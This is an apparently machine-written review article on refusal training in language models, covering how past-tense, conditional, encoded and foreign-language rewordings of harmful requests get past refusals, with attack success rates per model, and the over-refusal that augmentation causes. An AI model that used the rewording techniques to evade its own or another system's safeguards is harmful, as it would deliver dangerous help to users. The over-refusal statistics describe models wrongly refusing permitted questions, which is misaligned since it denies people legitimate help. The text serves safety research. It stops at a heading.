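# Adding reworded harmful requests to refusal training: tense and paraphrase augmentation and how far it generalizes

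## How refusals are trained and why wording can defeat them

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a large language model to decline harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or making weapons. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text, using a very large body of text (pretraining). They then continue training it on a much smaller set of chosen examples so that it behaves as an assistant (fine-tuning). Refusals come mostly from this second stage. The model refuses reliably when a request resembles the training examples, but much less reliably when the same request is worded differently. A rewording here means any change in phrasing that keeps what the request asks for, such as a change of tense or a question in place of a command. One remedy is to add reworded harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, to the training data.

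### How a model learns to refuse

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers write or collect pairs, each consisting of a harmful request and the refusal they want, and mix them with standard conversations, meaning ordinary helpful exchanges. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the wanted answers become more probable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on reducing mistaken refusals, gives the quantity that training minimizes. For a training set of N examples it comes to

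$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k}\log p\big(a_{i,k}\mid r_i,\ a_{i,1},\dots,a_{i,k-1}\big)$$

Here r_i is the request in example i, a_{i,k} is the k-th token (a word or part of a word) of the wanted answer, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token given the request and the earlier answer tokens. The N examples include the standard conversations and the refusal pairs. The formula has no term for harm, so training favors any weights that make refusal text likely after the requests in the refusal pairs. If those requests share a style as well as a harmful aim, the model can learn to use the style as a cue too.

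Refusal training can work with surprisingly little data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports that when about 5% of the training examples are refusal data, a model responds safely to roughly 95% of harmful prompts, and credits this result to *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023). The 2023 paper also found that too many safety examples made models overly cautious, and it already showed that the form of a prompt (instruction, question or opinion) strongly affected how safe the answers were.

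Two further methods usually follow. Preference training shows the model better and worse answers to the same request and shifts it toward the better ones. A common version, direct preference optimization, needs no separate scoring model (*Large Language Models*, 2026). Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers, scores them, and makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Most of the models that failed the past-tense test described below had gone through both, although Lambert (2025) gives a reason to expect these methods to cope better with unfamiliar wording. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict the next token in contexts close to the examples, whereas training on human feedback works on whole responses and generalizes far better across domains.

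OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe this weakness in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. When they gave the company's o3 model two requests for the same technical figures about igniting a fireworks material, it answered the neutrally worded one in full and refused the blunter one. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training reward to the product of the answer's safety and helpfulness scores, so the model is trained to produce a safe output rather than to decide correctly whether to comply or refuse. It still learns to refuse plainly harmful requests.

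### Why developers rely on generalization

No developer can write down every wording of every harmful request. Three tenses and two voices give six versions of a single question, before anyone changes its vocabulary, language or framing. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) conclude that refusal training has to work from a few examples of each harmful behavior and generalize to other wordings.

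A request is in distribution when it resembles the examples the model was fine-tuned to refuse, and out of distribution when it does not. The comparison is only with those examples, not with pretraining text. Pretraining text contains many questions about the past, so the model can easily understand and answer them, but they may be rare among the refusal examples.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, called this gap mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers more text, and more varied text, than safety training does, so a model can understand and follow some requests that its refusal training doesn't generalize to. Their main example was Base64, a scheme for encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could follow harmful requests in Base64 that they refused in plain English. Wei and colleagues also warned that larger models could make the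 problem worse, since abilities grow with scale and safety data might not broaden to match.

Encoded requests are unusual inputs, so it was reasonable to hope that refusal training would work better on requests in ordinary English. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite some evidence for this from studies in which preference training in English carried over to other languages. Switching languages seems like a much bigger change than switching tenses.

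### The past-tense result

"Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?", released in July 2024, tested 100 harmful requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, had rewritten as questions about the past. To take a harmless example, "write a guide to baking bread" would become "how did people bake bread in the past?" The researchers generated up to 20 rewrites per request and sent each to the model under test. They counted a request as a success for the attacker if at least one answer was harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests that succeed.

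The requests came from *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public test set for comparing attacks and defenses. (A "jailbreak" is a prompt that gets past a model's refusals.) It has 100 harmful requests in ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies; 55 are original and the rest come from earlier collections. Each is paired with a benign request on the same topic. For example, a request for a business plan for a fake charity is paired with a request for a description of businesses that have misused donations. These 100 borderline benign requests measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Chao and colleagues concede that some are close enough to harmful that providers could disagree about them.

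Andriushchenko and Flammarion obtained the following rates with GPT-4 deciding which answers were harmful. The two right-hand columns allow up to 20 attempts.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
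| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

Llama-3 8B did best against the past tense, but it ran with a system prompt (standing instructions ahead of the conversation) that stressed safety, so its 27% is not strictly comparable with the other rows. R2D2 is a research model trained against a different kind of attack, which appends optimized strings of characters to a request. That training evidently gave little protection here. The attack worked almost every time on requests about hacking and fraud, and less often on requests about harassment or sexual content, perhaps because these contain words that show they are harmful in any tense.

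Future-tense requests succeeded less often than past-tense ones on every model, though on most models they still succeeded far more often than direct requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion guess that refusal data may contain more requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The paper's appendix also prints the past-tense rewriting instructions under the future-tense heading, presumably by mistake, since the same instructions would be unlikely to produce such different results. Most of the original requests were commands, and the rewriting turned them into questions as well as moving them into the past, so the change of tense may not explain the whole effect.

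Their explanation for the whole pattern is that past-tense requests are out of distribution for refusal training. This is a plausible inference, but the companies behind most of these models do not publish their refusal data, so outsiders could not check how many past-tense examples it contained.

The version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025 adds OpenAI's early reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The past-tense ASR was 84% for o1-mini and 78% for o1-preview, although many of the answers were vaguer and less useful to an attacker. Newer models have since replaced all of these systems, but the weakness has lasted longer. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, August 2026) reported similar gaps between wordings in 16 open models.

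### What an attack success rate measures

An ASR depends on who or what decides whether an answer is harmful. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers mostly use an automated judge. Some judges are rules that search for stock refusal phrases and count an answer without them as a success. Others are language models that receive the original request, the answer and a set of criteria. The GPT-4 judge in the past-tense experiment rated answers from 1 to 10 and reserved 10 for a full violation. A second judge, Llama-3 70B, could label an answer unsafe only if it contained harmful content with specific details.

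The measured attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on which judge scores the responses. For the past-tense attack on GPT-4o, it was 88% with GPT-4 as the judge, 65% with Llama-3 70B and 73% with a rule-based judge. The rule-based judge also classified 34% of direct requests to GPT-4o mini as successful attacks, compared with 1% for each of the two model-based judges. Chao and colleagues compared judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 examples. Llama-3 70B matched the majority vote 90.7% of the time, GPT-4 90.3% and the rule-based judge 56.0%.

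More recent work gives reasons for caution about the 90% agreement figure. *MultiBreak* (2026) found two newer judges about 30% apart on the ASR of the same models, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) found judges only moderately correlated on individual answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found them close to chance on the outputs of attacked models. It included only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so it is better evidence about doubtful answers than about easy cases such as plain refusals. Neither GPT-4 nor Llama-3 70B was among the four judges.

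The number of attempts matters as much as the judge. If a single attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (p), at least one of twenty independent attempts will succeed 64% of the time. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests, without rewording them, to an older Llama model 50 times each at a setting that makes answers highly variable, and reached an ASR of 83%. An earlier study, which used a somewhat different judge, had reported 31% for one try.

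Comparing first attempts is fairer than comparing one direct request with twenty past-tense attempts. On the first attempt, GPT-4o's attack success rate still rose from 1% for direct requests to 57% for past-tense ones. If every request had a 57% chance of succeeding each time, nearly all of them would have succeeded within twenty independent attempts. The rate reached only 88%, and for many models it began to level off after about ten attempts. Some requests must therefore have succeeded almost at once, while others hardly ever did. Klerings and colleagues allow ten attempts and report the result as ASR@10.

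Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, and each request gets twenty independent answers that are all harmless, about a third of requests will still be counted as successful attacks. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported ASR, which relies on very many attempts, had the lowest ASR after a correction for false alarms.

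Mistakes of this kind can also distort comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected ASR for a single attempt as

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful answers the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. In their example, two models are both truly vulnerable half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the reported rates come out at 46% and 60%, because the judge errs in different directions on the two. The same could happen to one model before and after fine-tuning, if the training changes the style of its answers.

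The past-tense gap remains despite this. All three judges recorded a large jump on GPT-4o, and it appeared on the first attempt. But small differences between defenses mean little unless the judge and the number of attempts are the same.

### Augmentation

If refusals fail because the training data lacked a certain wording, the obvious fix is to add it. Augmentation means adding altered copies of existing examples to the training data. Here the copies are reworded harmful requests, each still paired with a refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo and cut the attack success rate (ASR) of past-tense requests from 74% to about zero.

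That success leaves two questions open. The first is how much the added training increases over-refusal. The benign counterpart of the fake-charity request asks what certain businesses have done, which closely resembles a harmful request put in the past tense, so a model that learns to refuse the harmful request may start refusing the benign one too. The second is whether refusals learned from one rewording transfer to rewordings held out of the training data, or whether developers must find and add each new one.

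## The cost in refused harmless questions

A model that learns to refuse more harmful requests usually refuses more harmless ones too. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) measured this on small open models by adding between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals, to 20,000 ordinary instructions. With 2,000 safety examples, the model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless questions, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", although it still followed general-purpose instructions. In the 2024 past-tense experiment, refusals of borderline benign requests also rose, from 3% to between 6% and 61%, depending on the share of refusals in the training data.

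The 50 questions came from an early version of a test suite that Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) published as *XSTest*. The full suite has 250 harmless questions in ten types that share vocabulary with harmful ones, and 200 harmful counterparts that differ by only a few words ("kill a Python process" against "kill a person"). Röttger and colleagues attributed the mistaken refusals to lexical overfitting. If "kill" occurs mostly in harmful training requests, a model can learn to refuse whenever the word appears. They could not check this directly because the developers of the models they tested had not published the training data.

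### Refusal triggers

Alarming words are only part of the problem, according to Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They write the training loss, the quantity that fine-tuning reduces, as

$$\alpha\sum_{i}\ell(h_i,r_i)+(1-\alpha)\sum_{j}\ell(b_j,a_j)$$

Here h_i is a harmful request and r_i its refusal, and b_j is a benign request and a_j its helpful answer. The loss ℓ is small when the model is likely to produce the wanted response. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between refusals and helpful answers. At α = 1 the model trains only on refusals, and at α = 0.2 each benign example counts four times as much as each harmful one.

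Harmless features of a harmful request other than its style can also become cues for refusal. One of the paper's examples asks for help with a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine customers. The deception makes the request harmful, but training can also link refusal to the phrase "can you help me", the making of a video and the promotion of a product. Xue and colleagues call these harmless features refusal triggers. Only the benign term in the training loss discourages the unwanted refusals, and only for the kinds of request it contains. If no benign training example resembles a request for a video, a model can refuse all such requests without raising its training loss.

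The test used GPT-4o to remove the harm from each harmful training request and keep the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet and retrieving documents legally. A rewritten request was kept as a "trigger" only if GPT-4o would answer it. GPT-4o then moved each trigger further from the original, first by changing only the words, then by dropping one element of the content, then by dropping any number of elements. The filing-cabinet request ended up as one about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

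These are the refusal rates for a variant of Llama-3 8B that rarely refused anything before the training:

| Harmless request | Before training | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger as extracted | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Same content in new words | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
| One element dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Several elements dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

Rewording the requests without changing their content had almost no effect on the refusal rate. The rate fell to 45% only as their content moved further from the original, and it was still more than twenty times the rate before training. The model had therefore learned to refuse based on the requests' content at least as much as their exact wording. However, every version of the filing-cabinet example is a command, so the test does not show how changing the tense or grammatical mood would have affected refusals.

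Xue and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 2, using a training method that places a few words of agreement before each refusal. At α = 0.2, refusals fell from 67% to 32% as the triggers lost content. But Llama 2 without this training also refused fewer of the later versions (3%, compared with 22% of the original triggers), so part of the drop probably occurred because the requests had become more innocent.

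The model's internal states are consistent with this explanation. In the trained Llama 2's internal representations, the general dialogue prompts it refused were closer to their nearest refusal triggers than the ones it answered. This is only a correlation, and it comes from a model trained at α = 1, with no benign data to weaken the link between triggers and refusal.

### Matched benign data

If triggers cause mistaken refusals, the obvious remedy is to put them into the benign half of the training data. Xue and colleagues did this with 248 examples, each built from a trigger and paired with a helpful answer. They compared these with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The results for the Llama-3 variant after supervised fine-tuning were:

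| Test | Before training | About 22,000 generic examples | 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Refusals of harmless requests* | | | |
| Koala (general dialogue) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| SQL-1K (database queries) | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| JailbreakBench, borderline benign | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| *Attack success rate (ASR)* | | | |
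| SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful | 80% | 0% | 3% |
| HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

OR-Bench has about 80,000 machine-generated harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, and its hard subset is limited to those that even strong models tend to refuse. SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI contain harmful requests instead.

Training on the matched set cut mistaken refusals on every test, with about a ninetieth of the data. It also let more harmful requests through, though still far fewer than before training. Safety fell more when Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. The matched data lowered refusals of JailbreakBench's borderline requests from 67% to 18%, but raised the attack success rate from 8.2% to 25.3% on SORRY-Bench and from 0.3% to 9.7% on HEx-PHI. They suggest that a model has trouble learning to refuse one request and answer another when the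 two are so similar.

Matched data brought refusals below the untrained model's level in only a few of the paper's results, although the paper describes this as the data's effect. The Llama-3 variant, for instance, refused 10% of JailbreakBench's borderline requests before training and 56% after training with matched data.

The comparison with generic data also looks too favorable. Refusals probably carried too much weight in the run with generic data, which produced a useless model that refused 96% of school mathematics problems. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* mixed up to 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 Alpaca instructions without breaking ordinary tasks. Xue and colleagues provide better evidence from benign sets built from more distant versions of the triggers. Refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55% with one element dropped and to 60% with several dropped, while the ASR on SORRY-Bench fell from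 8.0% to 3.5% and 4.2% respectively. The closeness of the benign examples to the harmful ones evidently affects both kinds of error.

All these figures come from a rule-based judge, and such judges miscount refusals of harmless requests too. When Röttger and colleagues used one on GPT-4's answers to their harmless questions, it flagged 13.2% as refusals, while human readers found full or partial refusals in 8.4%. For example, the judge wrongly flagged an answer that began with condolences for a dead hamster.

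Another remedy works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it reads a request. Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Shifts*, averaged the activations for 64 harmful requests and for 64 benign ones at one middle layer. They took the difference between the two averages as a refusal direction, R. Their method, ACTOR, then trains that layer so that a harmless request with activation vector v moves toward

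$$v-c\,\frac{R\cdot v}{\lVert R\rVert^2}\,R$$

where c is a constant. For a harmful request the minus sign becomes a plus. The fraction measures how far the request already lies along the refusal direction, so a harmless request that strongly resembles a harmful one gets a large correction, and a milder one gets a small correction. When Dabas and colleagues shifted every request by the same amount instead, the model produced nonsense.

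On Llama-2 7B, ACTOR raised the share of harmless requests answered from 62% to 91%, averaged over five over-refusal tests, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning reached 81%. With ACTOR, refusals of harmful requests fell from 99.6% to 99.0%. On Gemma 7B, the share of harmless requests answered rose only from 72% to 77%, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 94% to 92.5%. ACTOR still beat ordinary fine-tuning on Llama-2 7B when the training data included only 25 borderline requests, which agrees with Xue and colleagues' finding that a few well-chosen examples have a large effect.

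Dabas and colleagues measured safety on AdvBench, a collection of direct harmful requests, so this evidence doesn't show how the training affects refusal of reworded ones. They also found that borderline harmless requests lie between clearly harmless and clearly harmful ones in the model's activations. Reworded harmful requests that get past a model's refusals may lie in the same region. If so, training the model to answer more requests in that region could make the rewordings more effective.

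There is also no agreed definition of a harmless request. Dabas and colleagues cite a request for illicit trading techniques that OR-Bench labels harmless but that other people might want a model to refuse. A developer who trains on such labels adopts the judgment behind them.

### Questions about the past

Past-tense augmentation could teach a model to refuse questions because of their phrasing. If nearly every training question like "How did people do this in the 1990s?" is paired with a refusal, the model may start refusing ordinary questions about history. The natural way to counter this is to add harmless past-tense questions that are close in topic to the harmful ones and paired with real answers.

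Nobody appears to have tested whether training on past-tense refusals makes a model refuse harmless questions about the past. Andriushchenko and Flammarion balanced their past-tense refusals with general conversations from a public collection, OpenHermes-2.5. Some of these presumably ask about the past, but they did not match them to the harmful requests. They measured over-refusal on JailbreakBench's borderline benign requests, which are commands, so the fine-tuned model could have started refusing questions about history without affecting that score.

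Later work has not filled the gap. *PAST2HARM* (2026), mainly a paper about attacks, offers pairs of present-tense and past-tense requests for refusal training, but both requests in each pair are harmful. Klerings and colleagues retrained a model on refusals in several grammatical forms and kept safety examples to 1% of the data to limit over-refusal. They report that the model kept its general abilities, which makes widespread refusal of ordinary tasks unlikely, but they give no over-refusal rates after retraining.

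Gemma-2 2B provides a baseline for a model without past-tense refusal training. Given JailbreakBench's 100 borderline benign requests in eight grammatical forms, it answered 83 as past-tense questions, 84 as present-tense questions and 75 as commands. So it was about as willing to answer in the past tense as in the present. A researcher could run the same comparison before and after adding past-tense refusals to the training data. If the past-tense figure fell much further than the present-tense one, the tense itself would have become a trigger for refusal.

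XSTest already has a small set of suitable questions, since one of its ten types consists of 25 harmless questions about historical events, such as "Why did Saddam Hussein invade Kuwait?" In 2023 GPT-4 answered all 25. The largest Llama 2 model fully refused eight and partly refused one when it ran with its original system prompt, which stressed safety. Without that prompt, it refused one.

Röttger and colleagues observed that with the prompt, Llama 2 would not engage with questions that mentioned Hitler or other hateful figures and groups. This suggests that sensitive names were a large part of the problem, and the results are no evidence that the model was reacting to the past tense. They do show that making a model more cautious in general can make it much less useful for questions about history. The set is too small to detect a slight change, since each question is worth four percentage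 points. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* used an early version of the test that had no historical questions, so that study doesn't settle the point either.

A good test would also word each harmless question in several ways, because refusals of harmless requests can be as erratic as refusals of harmful ones. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) reworded 2,000 prompts from existing over-refusal tests, for about 10,000 prompts in all. Models often answered one version and refused a close equivalent. The overall refusal rate could hide this inconsistency. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused just under 5% of the prompts, but by the paper's measure about 41% of Mistral's refusals conflicted sharply with its answers to similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

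Those last two percentages need some caution. The measure compares each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model answered, using the model's own internal numbers, which may not be comparable between models. Anonto and colleagues also kept only prompts that automatic safety filters scored as neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe, so some may not be entirely harmless. Even so, a test with one wording per question can miss mistaken refusals that depend on the wording, which are the kind that past-tense training would be most likely to cause.

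### A hypothetical example with base rates

Over-refusal matters more when harmful requests are rare. In an invented example, an assistant receives a million requests a day. One in 10,000 is a harmful request whose wording gets past the assistant's refusals half the time, so the assistant gives 50 harmful answers a day. New refusal training prevents all 50 but also raises the refusal rate for harmless requests by one percentage point. That adds about 10,000 mistaken refusals a day, or 200 for each harmful answer prevented.

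In general, the number of extra mistaken refusals for each harmful answer prevented is

$$\frac{(1-q)\,\Delta_o}{q\,\Delta_s}$$

where q is the share of requests that are harmful and reworded in this way, Δ_o is the rise in the refusal rate for harmless requests, and Δ_s is the fall in the success rate of the harmful ones. In the example q is 0.0001, Δ_o is 0.01 and Δ_s is 0.5. Because q is so small, the ratio is high even though the training stops every harmful answer. If one request in 100 were harmful, the same training would cost only about two mistaken refusals for each harmful answer prevented.

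A count like this weights all errors equally, though some are more serious than others. Röttger and colleagues argue that exaggerated caution makes a model less helpful but does not obviously cause harm itself, so some of it is tolerable if the model becomes much safer. Refusing 200 harmless questions for each of the 50 harmful answers prevented is probably justified if those answers would have helped people build weapons, but hard to defend if they were tips for cheating at slot machines. It therefore makes little sense to accept the same ratio for all harmful requests, and developers have a reason to add reworded requests to refusal training for the most dangerous topics first.

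### Everyday requests

The example spreads the extra refusals evenly over all harmless requests, and released models do not behave like that. Klerings and colleagues ran a control experiment with 60 everyday prompts from No Robots, a public set of instructions, and tried each prompt ten times. They compared the results with those for JailbreakBench's borderline and harmful requests, all phrased as commands:

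| Model | Harmful | Borderline benign | Everyday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 99% | 35% | 0% |
| Apertus 8B | 94% | 20% | 1% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 90% | 10% | 0% |

A model can thus refuse a third of borderline requests and still almost never refuse someone who wants a recipe or a cover letter. Suppose that in the hypothetical example 1% of requests, or 10,000 a day, are borderline, and that the extra refusals fall only on them. A rise of one percentage point in their refusal rate would then add 100 mistaken refusals a day, or two for each harmful answer prevented. A rise of three points, the smallest in the 2024 experiment, would add six for each. These refusals would affect people with legitimate reasons to ask about sensitive subjects, such as historians and security researchers.

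The control experiment is small, however. Even if a model refuses none of 60 everyday prompts, its true refusal rate on such prompts could be as high as about 5%, and a rise of only one point was enough to produce 10,000 mistaken refusals in the hypothetical example. The three models had also been through their developers' full training, which used far more ordinary data than most augmentation experiments do. A smaller fine-tuning run can spread refusals well beyond borderline requests. In Xue and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning raised a Llama-3 variant's refusal rate on Koala's general dialogue prompts from 5% to 21%, even with matched benign data. At a million requests a day, that rise would mean roughly 160,000 more refusals.

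## Why refusals depend on grammatical form

Fine-tuning on past-tense refusals stopped GPT-3.5 Turbo from answering past-tense requests, but this result does not show why the tense had mattered. The reason affects what augmentation can fix. If a model does not recognize that a past-tense question is harmful, developers may have to teach it to recognize harm in each new wording. If it recognizes the harm but does not refuse, a modest number of new examples might teach it to refuse many wordings at once.

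### Eight forms of the same request

JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful and 100 borderline benign requests, all written as commands. Klerings and colleagues had a language model rewrite them in seven other grammatical forms. The forms differ in mood (command, question, statement or hypothetical), tense and voice, and one of them, nominalization, turns the main verb into a noun. The table gives an invented harmless example of each form. Its two right-hand columns show how many of the 100 requests in each set Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, answered in one attempt at each.

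| Form | Illustration | Harmful, answered | Borderline benign, answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Explain how to bake bread. | 0 | 75 |
| Statement | I would like to know how to bake bread. | 2 | 70 |
| Passive question | How is bread baked? | 10 | 92 |
| Present-tense question | How do people bake bread? | 11 | 84 |
| Future-tense question | How will people bake bread? | 12 | 84 |
| Past-tense question | How did people bake bread? | 17 | 83 |
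| Nominalized | What does the baking of bread involve? | 21 | 87 |
| Conditional | If someone wanted to bake bread, how would they do it? | 24 | 92 |

The main test covered 16 open models from eight families, ranging from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, with ten attempts per request. Conditional requests had the highest ASR@10 in every model, exceeding commands by between 15 percentage points (Tulu-3 70B) and 71 (Apertus 8B). Larger models did not reliably have a smaller gap, and in the Gemma-2, Gemma-3 and DeepSeek families the larger model had the wider one.

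WildGuard, an open model, classified the answers as refusals or harmful compliance. Its labels matched human labels on 91.7% of 120 answers. In nine of the ten disagreements, WildGuard labeled the answer a refusal and the human did not, so its mistakes probably lower the measured rates of harmful compliance.

A bigger worry is that the eight forms may not all ask for the same thing. Klerings and colleagues instructed the rewriting model to keep the meaning and checked samples by hand, but a command to write a tutorial asks for a finished tutorial, while a question about how people do something can be answered in general terms. Some of the gap may come from requests that became milder when they changed form.

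### Separating mood from tense

The past-tense attack of 2024 changed mood and tense together, but the present-tense questions separate the two effects. Gemma-2 2B answered none of the harmful commands, 11 of the present-tense questions and 17 of the past-tense ones. Asking a question accounts for about two-thirds of the increase, and the past tense for the rest. Klerings and colleagues report both effects, although six extra answers out of 100 give only a rough estimate of the tense effect in this model.

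The same comparison may explain why the future tense worked less well in 2024. Gemma-2 2B answered almost as many harmful questions in the future tense as in the present. If larger models behave similarly, future-tense requests succeeded mostly because they were questions, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion's guesses about how models treat future events aren't needed to explain the result. The conditional drew more harmful answers than a question in any tense, so a developer who added refusals only for past-tense requests would leave the most effective form out of the training data.

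### Do tenses differ more than languages?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the gap between tenses to how models represent text internally. Earlier research found that models trained mostly on English tend to map other languages onto English inside the network. A harmful request in French would then be represented much like its English version, and refusals learned in English would carry over. They suggest that different tenses need distinct representations, so refusals learned in the present tense do not carry over to the past tense. They did not examine any model's activations to check this.

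Other researchers have tested the part about languages using the refusal direction described earlier. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found such a direction in 13 open chat models. Removing it from a model's activations largely stopped refusals of harmful requests. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages. Removing the direction computed from English prompts also broke refusals in the other languages, and directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well.

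Languages seem to share a refusal mechanism, but that does not guarantee refusals in all of them. Without any intervention, Llama-3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 25% in Japanese, 29% in Korean and 83% in Yoruba. Outside English, the activations for harmful and harmless prompts were often poorly separated, which gave the refusal mechanism a weaker signal.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) reports still larger failures in languages with little training data. Qwen2.5 14B complied with 5% of harmful prompts in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The contrast Andriushchenko and Flammarion wanted to explain is therefore weaker than they assumed. Refusals carry over to languages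 the model handles well, but in Bashkir and Tajik they fail more often than they did for English past-tense requests on most of the models tested in 2024.

### Does the model still detect the harm?

Klerings and colleagues propose instead that the model represents a request's harmfulness whatever its grammatical form, but that refusal also depends on the form. They first use a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The method comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), which found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Strengthening the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether models treated the instructions as harmful.

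The probe averages the activations of harmful commands at each layer, and does the same for benign commands. It then checks which average a new request resembles more. At layer l the score is

$$s_l=\cos\big(h_l,\mu_l^{\text{harmful}}\big)-\cos\big(h_l,\mu_l^{\text{benign}}\big)$$

where h_l is the new request's activation vector, the two μ terms are the averages, and the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If the mean score over all layers is zero or more, the probe classifies the request as harmful. Klerings and colleagues built the probe from 70% of the commands and tested it on the other 30% of requests in all eight forms. Accuracy was about 70% on commands and stayed close to that in the other forms, while the attack success rate varied widely.

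A probe with 70% accuracy can support only part of this argument. Half the requests are harmful, so guessing would give 50%. Each test split has only 60 requests, so the margin of error at 70% accuracy is about 12 points either way, and even testing on all 200 requests would leave it at about six. The test could therefore miss a moderate loss of recognition in one grammatical form.

The probe might also be detecting something other than harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that identified harmful prompts with over 98% accuracy on familiar data. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something innocent and keep the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the innocent prompts, accuracy rose to 83%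 to 100%. The probes had learned typical instruction patterns, and a further test showed that they had also learned alarming words.

Klerings and colleagues' design avoids part of this problem. Their harmful and benign training requests were all commands on similar topics, so the probe could not separate them by grammatical form. It could still have used alarming words, and its accuracy might have stayed stable because most of those words remain when the tense or mood changes.

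Gemma-2 2B's answers give better support for the claim. If the model is counted as right when it answers a borderline benign request or gives no harmful answer to a harmful one, the table above implies that it was right on 87.5% of commands, 84% of conditionals, and between 83% and 91% of requests in each of the eight forms. It told the two kinds of request apart about equally well in every form, but how readily it refused varied. It refused 25 borderline benign requests phrased as commands and only eight phrased as conditionals, so training it to refuse more conditionals could easily bring back some of those mistaken refusals. These results come from one small model with one attempt per request, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that rewording stops the model from recognizing harmful requests.

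Recognition does seem to fail in some other attacks. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small models on artificial data in which they controlled both the task and its subject, and ran similar checks on Llama models. Safety fine-tuning slightly changed the weights, and this change acted mainly on unsafe inputs, moving their activations away from those of safe ones. The change had little effect on successful attacks because their activations were close to those of safe inputs. One of these attacks resembled a rewording, in that it replaced a task symbol with another that had the same function but was absent from the safety training.

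Jain and colleagues did not measure harm and refusal separately, so what they saw could partly be a missing refusal signal. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B and found that different attacks suppressed different signals. Asking the model to play a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. An automated attack that repeatedly rewrites the request suppressed the harm signal instead, and hiding the request in computer code suppressed both. These attacks changed more than grammar, but the result for rewritten requests suggests that a model may not recognize harm in every rewording, even though it still does after a change of grammatical mood.

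### Strengthening a command signal

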